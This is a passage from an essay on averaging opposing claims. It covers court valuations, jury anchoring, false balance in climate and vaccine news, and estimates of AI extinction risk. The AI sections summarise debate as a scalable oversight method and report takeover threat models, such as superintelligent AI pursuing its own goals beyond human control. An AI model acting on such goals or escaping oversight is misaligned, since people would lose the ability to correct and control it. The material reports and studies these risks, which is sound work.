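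He remarked that Ramcell "rolled the dice" on this question by opposing any addition without suggesting a smaller one. The midpoint of 0 and 5.22 is 2.61, which would have been better for Ramcell than the 3.22 it got. Taking an extreme position helps an advocate when the decision-maker averages the two sides' numbers, but a decision-maker who wants reasons may start from the other side's number.

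Thompson estimated long-term growth by halving a forecast for the whole economy, without explaining why half was right. Musey averaged eight forecasts and adjusted for Jackson's slow population growth, which the judge found more convincing. But one of the eight forecasts was 7 per cent, higher than Musey's discount rate of 6.8 per cent, and a company that grew faster than its discount rate for ever would be worth an infinite amount. The judge removed that forecast and kept the rest of Musey's method. The growth rate had little effect on the final value, because the judge also adopted Thompson's formula for the later years, in which the company has to pay for growth with new investment.

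The revenue forecast was the hardest question. Jackson counted customers by the area codes of their phones, but people kept their numbers when they moved, so its records were wrong by an unknown amount. Thompson didn't correct for this. Musey replaced Jackson's results with Verizon's national ones, which raised Jackson's share of the local market from 14 to 47 per cent in one year. The judge thought this went too far, because Jackson had a strong local competitor and had used the Verizon brand only since 2009.

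He therefore ran the corrected model twice. Thompson's forecast gave $9,679.29 a share, and Musey's gave $15,630.23. The judge thought Thompson's more credible and gave it 70 per cent of the weight:

0.7 × $9,679.29 + 0.3 × $15,630.23 = $11,464.57

He described the two forecasts as "two possible states of the world", a situation that suits a weighted average. But he averaged only after settling the other disagreements, when the gap had shrunk from about $30,300 to $5,950. Even an equal split of the remaining gap would have given $12,655, much closer to his ruling than the original midpoint.

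The opinion gives no calculation for the 70 and 30 per cent weights. Weights of 60 and 40 would have added about $595 a share and would be hard to prove wrong. The judge does not claim to have found the true value. Like judges who halve the gap, he compromised, but he did so openly and gave reasons for leaning one way. Because he compromised only on the last question, he could be wrong by hundreds of dollars, rather than by the thousands possible if he had split the difference on all the questions together.

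### Awards that follow the demand

Some awards can't be broken down in this way. Nobody can calculate what a year of pain is worth, and jurors have little to go on except the injury and the figure that the injured person's lawyer suggests. Psychologists call the influence of such a figure *anchoring*.

John Malouff and Nicola Schutte (1989) gave mock jurors the same injury case with different demands. The average award was about $90,000 when the lawyer asked for $100,000 and about $420,000 when he asked for $700,000. Each extra dollar demanded raised the average award by about 55 cents, close to the 50 cents expected if jurors split the difference between the demand and zero.

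Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein (1996) tested more extreme demands in a case about a woman who blamed her cancer on birth control pills. Mock jurors awarded about $1,000 on average when she asked for $100, $36,000 when she asked for $20,000, and $440,000 when she asked for $5 million. When she asked for $1 billion, they awarded about $490,000, which was still more than she got with any smaller demand. Awards rose with her demand up to $5 million and then nearly levelled off, much as Bazerman and Farber's arbitrators stopped rewarding a union for asking for more.

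People who split the difference know they are using both figures, but jurors influenced by an anchor may think they are judging only the injury. A listener who rejects the midpoint can therefore still give an answer that depends on how much each side asked for. One precaution is to write down an estimate before hearing the demands, which arbitrators could do by reading the evidence first.

### Two advocates or one investigator

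Courts could avoid exaggerated claims by appointing one neutral person to investigate, as courts in much of continental Europe do more than American courts. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began a series of experiments comparing this approach with the use of opposing advocates.

In one experiment, researchers led some participants to expect that a defendant had broken the law, then gave them an evenly balanced case to judge. This expectation influenced their verdicts less when opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did.

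In another experiment, law students acting as lawyers could pay to uncover facts about a dispute. When most of the facts were against one side, that side's advocate searched harder, so the judge saw a more even mixture of evidence than really existed. Suppose 75 of a hundred facts favour the defendant and 25 favour the plaintiff. An investigator who picks 20 at random will find about 15 for the defendant and 5 for the plaintiff, but two advocates who each present their ten best facts will make the case look like a tie. A judge who counts facts, or who averages the two conclusions, will be misled even if every fact is true.

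In 1978 Thibaut and Walker argued that neutral inquiry is better for finding the truth, and that adversary procedures are better for dividing things fairly between people whose interests conflict. This is close to the distinction between an estimate and a settlement. Judges often need to both find the truth and divide things fairly, so neither procedure suits their work perfectly.

Researchers in AI safety have revived the question because people may soon need to judge answers they can't check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Weaker AI models acting as judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of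 the time after a debate, compared with 48 per cent without one. For human judges, the figures were 88 and 60 per cent.

Debate doesn't always help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that weaker judges answered more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser that had been told to argue for one answer, right or wrong. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judging disputed claims about COVID-19 were about 10 per cent more accurate with two opposed AI advisers than with one, though people who began with sceptical views gained less. The debaters in both studies were much weaker than today's best models, so the results don't show whether a person could follow a debate between systems far more capable than themselves.

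A listener who averaged the debaters' positions would have learned nothing from these debates. The researchers assigned one debater to each answer, so the midpoint was always 50 per cent, whichever answer was right. The judges learned only from the arguments, for example when one debater quoted a passage that contradicted the other debater.

Listeners don't need to be experts to use arguments in this way. The judge in the Ramcell case said he couldn't tell which expert had taken the correct growth figures from an industry database. But he could see that a company can't grow at 7 per cent for ever if its discount rate is 6.8 per cent, because he only had to compare two numbers from the same expert.

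## How the choice of speakers sets the midpoint

In the debates just described, researchers assigned one speaker to each answer. In public life a producer, an editor or a lobbyist chooses the speakers, and that choice can set the midpoint even if none of them exaggerates.

Suppose a hundred scientists each estimate the chance that a chemical harms people. Ninety-seven say 95 per cent and three say 10 per cent, so the average is about 92 per cent. A television producer who books one guest from each camp gives viewers a midpoint of 52.5 per cent. Viewers can't fix this by correcting for exaggeration, because neither guest has exaggerated. They need to know how many scientists agree with each guest.

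The two most extreme speakers can give a more accurate midpoint than two chosen at random. Suppose a hundred scientists independently estimate a number, and their estimates follow a bell curve centred on the truth and are typically off by about 20. The midpoint of two scientists chosen at random is typically off by 14. The midpoint of the lowest and highest estimates is typically off by only 6, because those two are usually about equally far from the truth in opposite directions. But if another scientist joins with an estimate that is 200 too high, the average of all the estimates rises by only about 2, while the midpoint of the extremes is about 75 too high.

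False balance, the impression that two sides are more evenly supported than they are, can be slight or severe. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American scientists in 2014, 65 per cent favoured building more nuclear power plants. Inviting one guest for and one against would understate that support, but by much less than in the example of the chemical.

### Two sides in climate news

Reporters have had good reasons to look for a second side. Until 1987, American regulators enforced the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to air all sides of controversial public issues. In *Special Interests and the Media*, the economist Shapiro (2014) adds that quoting a critic lets reporters avoid seeming to endorse a claim they have no time to check. Reporters sometimes kept up the habit after the controversy had ended. The New York Times, for example, routinely quoted the tobacco industry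 about the link between smoking and cancer until 1979.

In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a count of climate stories in leading American newspapers. More than half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes explained it. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) analysed 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspaper sources across five countries. By contrast, about 90 per cent of these represented the scientific consensus accurately, according to the climate news site Grist. The two counts cover different countries, so they don't measure the change exactly, but Shapiro also cites research by Maxwell Boykoff in which equal treatment was the norm in the American press only until the mid-2000s.

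The argument has since moved from the science to the policies. In the non-profit Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit's release *Climate science scepticism disappearing from UK newspapers* (2025), the former BBC presenter Robin Lustig welcomed a marked reduction in denial. But opposition to climate action in British national newspapers reached a record in 2025, according to Press Gazette's *Record opposition to climate action in UK national newspapers in 2025*.

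Newspapers also choose between speakers when they decide whose press releases to use. Rachel Wetts compared climate press releases with the coverage that followed. Courthouse News reports that newspapers cited about 16 per cent of releases from business coalitions and trade groups, but only 2.9 per cent of those from groups that approached the issue through science and technology. Popular Science's *Major news outlets are handing the mic to big business* reports that most of the business releases supported action on climate change, although the news often portrays business as opposed. A reader who took the middle of that coverage would be giving weight to a business view that most of the business releases did not express.

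### When a reply from the other side tells the listener nothing

Shapiro's model explains why quoting both sides can inform the public on minor issues and fail on major ones. A voter wants to know which of two answers is correct and initially considers them equally likely. Experts either all agree, in which case they are right, or split evenly. Two interested parties, such as an oil company and a maker of wind turbines, each want the voter to believe a different answer as strongly as possible.

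1. The parties see what the experts think, and each decides whether to pay an expert to represent it. The fee is higher if the rest of the profession disagrees, because the expert loses standing.
2. A journalist asks one expert, chosen at random.
3. The journalist calls the party that dislikes this expert's answer. If the party has an expert of its own, the journalist reports both views. If not, the party has no comment and the journalist reports one view.
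4. The voter reads the report and decides what to believe.

Suppose an expert charges $2 million to contradict a united profession and $500,000 to take a side in a divided one. On a minor issue, each party would gain $3 million from moving the voter's belief from 0 to 100 per cent, and proportionately less from a smaller shift. If the parties hire experts only when the profession is divided, the voter can fully believe a one-sided report and stay at 50 per cent after a two-sided one.

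Neither party then has a reason to behave differently. If the profession is united against a party, hiring an expert would move the voter from 0 to 50 per cent. That is worth $1.5 million to the party, which is less than the fee in that case. If the profession is divided, there is an even chance that the journalist will first reach an expert from the other side, so hiring is worth $750,000 on average, which is more than the fee in that case. The voter therefore learns exactly what the experts think, because the parties' self-interest ensures that a reply appears only when the experts disagree.

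Now suppose the full shift is worth $300 million. A party can then gain $150 million by paying a $2 million fee to have an expert contradict a united profession. Both parties hire experts whatever the profession thinks, so every report has two sides and the voter stays at 50 per cent. This is reasonable, because the report would have been the same whichever answer was right and so gives the voter no information about which one is.

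Reporting is also more likely to fail when experts usually agree. If experts agree on only one issue in ten, a single expert chosen at random is right 55 per cent of the time, so an unanswered quotation raises the voter's confidence only to 55 per cent. A reply gains a party so little that both parties may decide not to pay for one. If experts agree on nine issues in ten, an unanswered quotation raises the voter's confidence to 95 per cent, and each party will pay to prevent that. Shapiro concludes that the public remains ignorant about climate change because the issue is important and science can settle it.

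On such an issue, a journalist who quoted only one random expert would leave the voter with a belief that was right 95 per cent of the time. Shapiro shows that even a journalist known to favour one side informs the voter better than a balanced one. If the first expert agrees with her, she has no reason to look for a reply, so when she prints both views, the voter can infer that the first expert disagreed with her. Shapiro mentions research on American cable news which found that Fox, which leans right, was far more likely than MSNBC, which leans left, to present equal numbers of climate advocates and sceptics. A viewer who knew both channels' leanings could have worked out which side the science favoured.

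The failure also depends on both parties having the money to hire experts. If only the oil company could hire one, the voter could infer from any two-sided report that the random expert had contradicted the company, so the company would gain nothing by hiring. When both parties hire experts, the voter can't tell which of the two quotations came from the random expert.

Interested parties behave somewhat like those in the model. In a leaked 1998 memo, a public relations representative of the American Petroleum Institute proposed recruiting and training five scientists for media work and judging success partly by the share of articles that raised questions about climate science. By contrast, when researchers found in the 1970s that chemicals in spray cans were damaging the ozone layer, manufacturers had cheap substitutes and much less to lose. They ran a public relations campaign, but academic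 and government voices seem to have dominated the discussion, and consumers switched quickly.

Shapiro's survey evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. Americans who read a newspaper every day were 18 percentage points more likely than others to know which party controlled the House of Representatives, but hardly more likely to think there was solid evidence of global warming. American journalists were nearly twice as likely as German ones to define objectivity as expressing each side's position fairly, and the American public was more sceptical about climate change. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and Shapiro acknowledges that people's answers about the climate may reflect their politics.

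### Readers who know the count

Shapiro's voter never sees how many experts are on each side. A reporter could quote both sides and also tell readers where most experts stand, a practice called *weight-of-evidence reporting*. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion*, the psychologist Koehler (2016) tested whether readers who know exactly how many experts are on each side can ignore the quotations.

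In three of Koehler's experiments, people estimated the overall scores that a review website had given ten unnamed films. Critics had agreed that five were good and had given the other five mixed reviews. Everyone saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and another from the most negative one, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the excerpts.

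People who read the opposed excerpts separated the good films from the mediocre ones less clearly than people who saw only the count. The effect was small in the first two experiments (d = 0.29 and 0.35) and larger in the third (d = 0.59), where people had to score each excerpt and so had to read it. In the first experiment, excerpt readers gave the good films 88.4 points out of 100 on average, compared with 90.0 from the count-only group. In the third, the figures were 84.0 and 88.9. So the readers mostly relied on the count, and the excerpts moved their ratings slightly away from it.

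The fourth experiment used a panel of leading American economists who say each month whether they agree with a statement about policy. Each of 393 participants saw the panel's verdict on one of four statements, and some also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random panel members share an opinion |
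|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Higher taxi fares at busy times benefit consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

Koehler asked people how much the economists agreed, how likely two random panel members were to share an opinion, and how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement. The last column of the table follows from the other three, so the comments could not change the correct answer to the second question. People who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists about the carbon tax and taxi fares, and were less willing to base government policy on the panel's view. The comments had little effect on the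 two divided issues. This difference between the agreed and divided issues accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in how much agreement people perceived.

Koehler suggests several possible reasons. People may forget to allow for how a speaker was chosen. In an older experiment, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of prison guards in general, even when they knew that the interviewers had picked an unusually cruel one. Readers who see one expert on each side may also start from an even split and not move far enough from it, so they partly split the difference even while they look at the correct count.

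### Warnings, statements and extra guests

Reporters can't always leave a speaker out. When President Trump warned in September 2025 that taking paracetamol during pregnancy could cause autism, newspapers couldn't ignore him. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* argues that some coverage was misleading because it presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid sides. In such cases, reporters have to fix the problem through what they add to the story.

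In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) asked 714 Americans what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The usual estimate is about 97 per cent. Most participants first read a mock news article that gave mainstream scientists and contrarians equal treatment, and some read a warning or a statement of the consensus before the article.

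| Read beforehand | Balanced article | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 68.9% |
| Nothing | Yes | 63.5% |
| An explanation of how false balance misleads | Yes | 70.0% |
| Studies showing 97 per cent agreement | Yes | 86.1% |
| Both | Yes | 83.9% |

The article lowered people's estimates by about five points but had no significant effect on their own views about climate change or their support for policies. Explaining the tactic beforehand offset this drop, and stating the consensus far more than offset it. But no group read about the consensus without also reading the article, so the experiment can't show whether the article still lowered estimates among people who had been told the consensus. Koehler's experiments included that comparison, and the quotations reduced accuracy or perceived agreement even when people knew the count.

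A statement about the weight of evidence can also help if it comes after the opposing claims. Imundo (2021), working with David Rapp, ran three experiments in which contrarian claims lowered people's estimates of agreement among climate experts, even next to a mainstream view and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. The estimates did not fall among people who then read such a statement. In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), the two researchers suggest that these statements let journalists report fringe views without making a consensus look controversial.

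*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) compared about 3,500 people who read a consensus message with as many who didn't. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement in every country, by about half a standard deviation overall (d = 0.47), though the size of the effect varied. In the 2025 experiments in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, misinformation lowered people's estimates of agreement and their acceptance of climate science, but not every link between the two was significant.

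Another remedy is to invite more speakers from the stronger side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this in three experiments with 887 participants, most of them German university students, who watched a mock television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease. In one version, three science advocates faced three people who rejected the science, and in another, five faced one. The change made no reliable difference to how much the discussion damaged viewers' opinion of the vaccine, although averaging the speakers' opinions would have raised their support from 50 to 83 per cent.

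In the last two experiments, at least 80 per cent of the students correctly remembered how many speakers each side had, so most had noticed the imbalance. In the first two experiments, only one person per side could speak. In the third, everybody spoke, but Schmid and colleagues divided the same arguments among them. The extra guests therefore added no new arguments, and viewers may have responded to the arguments rather than the number of speakers. A spoken rebuttal did reduce the damage in the second and third experiments, accounting for 6 to 15 per cent of the variation in how much people's views changed.

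Warning viewers about false balance before the discussion also helped, but less. Where the warning had a significant effect, it accounted for 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in the results. It protected viewers' intention to get the vaccine and their confidence in it in both experiments that included the warning, but protected their general attitude to it in only one. The warning was general, and viewers had to decide whether it applied to the programme they were about to see.

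### Whether a more extreme speaker moves the middle

Some campaigners think extremists on their own side help them by making moderate demands look like the middle ground. Suppose two speakers claim 20 and 60, so the midpoint is 40. A third speaker then claims 100. The listener now arrives at 60, the second speaker's original claim, whether they average all three claims, take the median or split the difference between the extremes.

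Real listeners may not follow any of these rules. Sociologists call the influence of radical activists on their moderate allies the *radical flank effect*. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, but those who also read about a radical group in the same movement, which used tactics such as property destruction or violence, thought the moderate group was less radical and supported it more.

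The radicals' tactics, not their demands, produced this effect, which counts against the idea that a speaker can shift the middle just by asking for more. Violence may also harm the whole movement. In 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported experiments in which extreme protest reduced support for the protesters' cause.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they surveyed the same British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway in 2022. People who had become more aware of the group also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. This is a correlation, and people who were warming to environmental groups may have paid more attention to both groups.

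These researchers measured support for organisations, and somebody can come to like a moderate group better without changing their estimate of how fast the sea will rise. Koehler's third film experiment comes closer to measuring an estimate. Some people read two typical reviews of each film, others read the most positive and most negative ones, and a third group saw only the count. When rating how much the critics agreed, people who read typical reviews averaged 4.48, those who saw only the count averaged 3.63, and those who read extreme reviews averaged 2.53. But the scores the groups gave the films differed by only a few points. Koehler used extremes from both sides, so he did not test whether one extreme speaker shifts the middle. His result suggests that extreme speakers can make a field look much more divided without greatly changing what people conclude.

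Numbers may influence listeners differently from political demands. The mock jurors' awards showed that an extreme claim can shift the estimate of a listener with little other information toward it, but that this effect weakens as the claim becomes absurd.

### Small effects, wrong majorities and unwelcome guests

Research on false balance has found small effects. Koehler's readers moved their estimates for good films by at most about 5 points out of 100, and Cook's participants moved by about 5. But these people read a few excerpts or one article, whereas a news audience may hear from the same opponents for years. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found that repeating a sceptical claim once made it seem truer, even to people who accepted climate science.

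The consequences can also be serious when people act on their conclusions. After the doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested in 1998 that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism, nearly a third of British press articles on the subject up to 2006 presented arguments on both sides. Shapiro cites a survey in which 53 per cent of British adults thought the evidence on the two sides was equal. Use of the vaccine fell between 1998 and 2004, while use of childhood vaccines he had not criticised did not. The scare may have put parents off even without balanced reporting, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall was due to balance.

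A majority of experts can also be wrong. Most doctors once blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria were a major cause. Shapiro's model excludes such cases by assuming that united experts are always right. But the possibility of error doesn't justify the midpoint. If a united profession is right nine times in ten, a listener who knows nothing else should be 90 per cent confident in its view. Moving to 50 per cent would ignore the profession's record.

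Counting experts is also difficult, because somebody has to decide who is an expert and what to ask. More than 31,000 people with science degrees signed the Oregon Petition, which denied that human greenhouse gas emissions were disrupting the climate. Cook and colleagues point out that a bachelor's degree was enough to sign, that over 99 per cent of the signatories had no expertise in climate science, and that all the signatories together made up about 0.3 per cent of Americans who had earned science degrees since 1970.

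A survey's wording can also affect how much agreement researchers find. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), researchers asked scientists in Argentina whether a virus causes Covid-19. Only 78 per cent agreed in the first survey, but more than 99 per cent agreed with a reworded statement in the second. One possible explanation is that some scientists thought the philosopher who sent the first survey was testing their grasp of what counts as proof. The second figure has a weakness too, because only 143 of the 577 scientists replied.

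People can also use the charge of false balance to exclude opponents who have a reasonable case. Pielke, in *Climate journalism is broken*, argues that the campaign against balance has driven certain voices out of the established media, so that climate stories now include only people who support the preferred narrative. He is a party to these disputes, but his complaint deserves an answer. The finding that 90 per cent of articles were accurate doesn't answer it, because it covers only whether they correctly reported that humans are warming the planet. Scientists who agree about that may still disagree about how warming affects a particular kind of storm, and a newspaper could report the cause of warming accurately while hiding the disagreement about storms.

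People can also extend the charge of false balance from a settled question to an open one. Lustig, the former BBC presenter, warned the BBC not to repeat its mistake on climate science by seeking a false balance on climate solutions. But the choice of policy depends on costs and values as well as physics, so the consensus on warming can't show that critics of a particular policy are a fringe. Excluding them requires evidence about that policy. On newer questions, such as the risks of AI, there may be no consensus to cite.

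Shapiro's model suggests another reason for journalists not to stop calling opponents altogether. On minor issues, the voter can trust a one-sided report because the journalist asked for a reply and nobody thought it worth paying for one. If journalists no longer ask, one-sided reports will also appear when experts are evenly divided, and the voter will not be able to tell them from reports that reflect a consensus. A voter who trusts every unopposed expert will be right 95 per cent of the time if experts agree on nine issues in ten, but only 55 per cent of the time if they agree on one in ten.

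## Averaging views on AI risk

Researchers agree far less about the dangers of AI than climate scientists do about the cause of warming, on which 97 per cent agree. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving, one of the three researchers who proposed AI debate in 2018, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as putting the chance of catastrophe below 0.01 per cent. A listener who splits the difference gets 25 per cent, or 1 per cent using the geometric mean of their odds. Either way, the listener ignores most of the debate, because many participants don't think the chance of extinction is the main question.

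### Positions that don't lie on one line

People who think the risk of takeover or extinction is high expect AI to become far more capable than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent systems would develop their own goals, could defeat humans to achieve them, and would be too complex for humans to control (summarised in Morris 2026, *VET*). Others are worried but less certain. Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

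A second group expects AI to be powerful but slow to change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, which will limit how fast society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they treat *alignment*, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, as one defence among many. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

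Advocates of fast AI development expect the same powerful AI as the pessimists do, but think it will cure diseases and make everyone rich. Morris cites essays by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen. People who expect these benefits see each year of delay as a loss.

A fourth group wants to focus on the harm AI does now. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that it was a marketing term even when researchers coined it in the 1950s. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, object to the systems, the companies behind them and the governments those companies influence.

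| Position | Will AI soon be far more capable? | Will it change society quickly? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Yes | Yes | People lose control of AI |
| Slow absorption | It will keep improving quickly | No | Institutions fail to adapt |
| Enthusiasm for speed | Yes | Yes | Delay |
| Present harms | Doubtful | It already does damage | Existing products and the firms that sell them |

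The pessimist and the enthusiast agree on the first two questions and disagree about whether the result will be good. A listener who averages extinction and abundance will expect a moderately changed world, which is roughly what the second group expects. But the pessimist and the enthusiast both think that outcome unlikely. The listener has made the same mistake as the people who thought Hurricane Dorian was heading for Jacksonville.

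One person can even hold both extreme views. Morris counts an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the enthusiastic ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records that Amodei has also put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Many researchers also see both extremes as possible. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, about two thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones.

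Kapoor and colleagues chart views on AI along two axes, how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They place the industry's leaders and some of its strongest critics in the same corner, since both expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. They place themselves in the corner for people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, which is not halfway between the others. Morris instead sorts opinions by three questions: whether AI is good or bad, how well it works, and how fast it is advancing. She argues that all four common stances exaggerate something, including the "normal technology" view, which can look like the sensible middle.

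Bender and Muldowney call it "untenable" to admit the harms of AI while leaving room for responsible use. They may be wrong, but a position is not more likely to be true just because it lies between theirs and an AI salesman's.

### What different midpoints would be

The best-known probabilities come from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of the researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median was 5 per cent, and their mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. Another group answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment that results from human inability to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The wording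 of the question therefore changed the median by as much as some real disagreements do.

Later surveys asked other people about other events.

| Who answered | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | Middle half 14–50%, range 5–95% |
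| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Much the same as in 2023 | 40–60% | Mean 50.5% |
| Panel of AI experts, May and June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | – |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

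The second and third groups had already decided that the risk deserved their time. Anyone who invites speakers from those groups will get a higher average, as the television producer did by inviting one guest from each camp. Averaging the estimates that become famous also gives a higher figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes estimates from eleven people, from LeCun to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99.9 per cent. If we take the middle of each range they gave, the median is 20 per cent and the mean about 41 per cent, far above the figures for researchers in general. People who expect little from AI have less reason to publish a number.

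The choice of pair and the choice of scale both matter a great deal.

| Pair | Ordinary midpoint | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy (99.9%) and LeCun (0.01%) | 50% | 24% |
| Yudkowsky (95%) and LeCun (0.01%) | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Existential-risk leaders (25%) and AI researchers (5%) | 15% | 11.7% |
| Panel experts if progress is rapid (10%) and slow (2%) | 6% | 4.5% |

Yudkowsky says more than 95 per cent and LeCun less than 0.01 per cent, so treating these as exact figures overstates their precision. Replacing Yampolskiy with Yudkowsky hardly changes the ordinary midpoint but cuts the geometric mean to about a sixth. The geometric mean thus depends heavily on whether a man who is almost certain of doom says 95 or 99.9 per cent, a difference he probably can't justify.

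Only the ordinary midpoint makes sense in the last row, because the two figures are the same experts' estimates for alternative futures. A listener who thinks those two futures equally likely, and ignores any in between, should estimate 6 per cent.

The numbers in the other rows often describe different events. In 2023 Christiano gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would have irreversibly spoiled its future by then. Only the last figure is on the list of eleven. If one speaker gives the chance of death and another gives the chance of a ruined future, the midpoint isn't an estimate of either.

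It is easier to compromise on policy than on probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The American public wants to slow AI but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Slowing down may be a good settlement between people who want to race and people who want to stop, and a good hedge for someone who thinks the risk is only 2 per cent, so its popularity doesn't show how large the risk is.

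### Who gains from which answer

Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain from being believed. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes factions that sometimes speak in code, some motivated by revenue and others by national security.

AI companies have conflicting interests. Investors want to hear that the technology will soon be very powerful, while customers and regulators want to hear that it is safe. Warning of danger can also advertise how powerful the technology is, or build support for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. When American companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, China called it a Cold War tactic, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

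Some insiders think the companies understate the danger. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to "sound sensible" but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his message, in which he denies that the warnings are a marketing stunt. If he is right, these companies' public statements tend to understate the risk, like those of the cautious climate scientists.

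Employees' warnings also seem to go against their own interests. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 people who work at leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who could both lose money in a slowdown. But they asked for an arrangement that would bind everyone, so their firms wouldn't fall behind. They therefore risked less than they would have by promising to stop alone.

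People who warn about extinction have careers, grants and books that depend on the subject, and those who have spent decades on it would lose standing if the danger turned out to be small. Sceptics also have careers at stake. Kapoor and colleagues used their article to announce a new non-profit organisation founded on their view of AI, and they have defended a version of that view since 2025. Butterick (2026), who writes in *Big AI to humanity* that media predictions of catastrophe are stuck in science fiction, is one of the lawyers in eight lawsuits against AI companies. Forecasters have reason to defend their past predictions because their reputations depend on them.

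None of this proves that anybody is insincere or wrong. A list of motives doesn't show which side exaggerates more, and neither does the gap between two estimates, as with the Potts appraisals.

If advocates know that a listener will average their estimates, the worried side also has an advantage, because it can exaggerate upward while a sceptic whose estimate is already close to zero has almost no room to exaggerate downward. It is unknown whether people in this debate choose their numbers with that in mind.

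A track record would help the listener correct each side's claims, but nobody can build one by forecasting human extinction. The most useful evidence therefore comes from forecasters who explained their reasons at length and from shorter-term questions whose answers are already known.

### When worried and sceptical forecasters worked together

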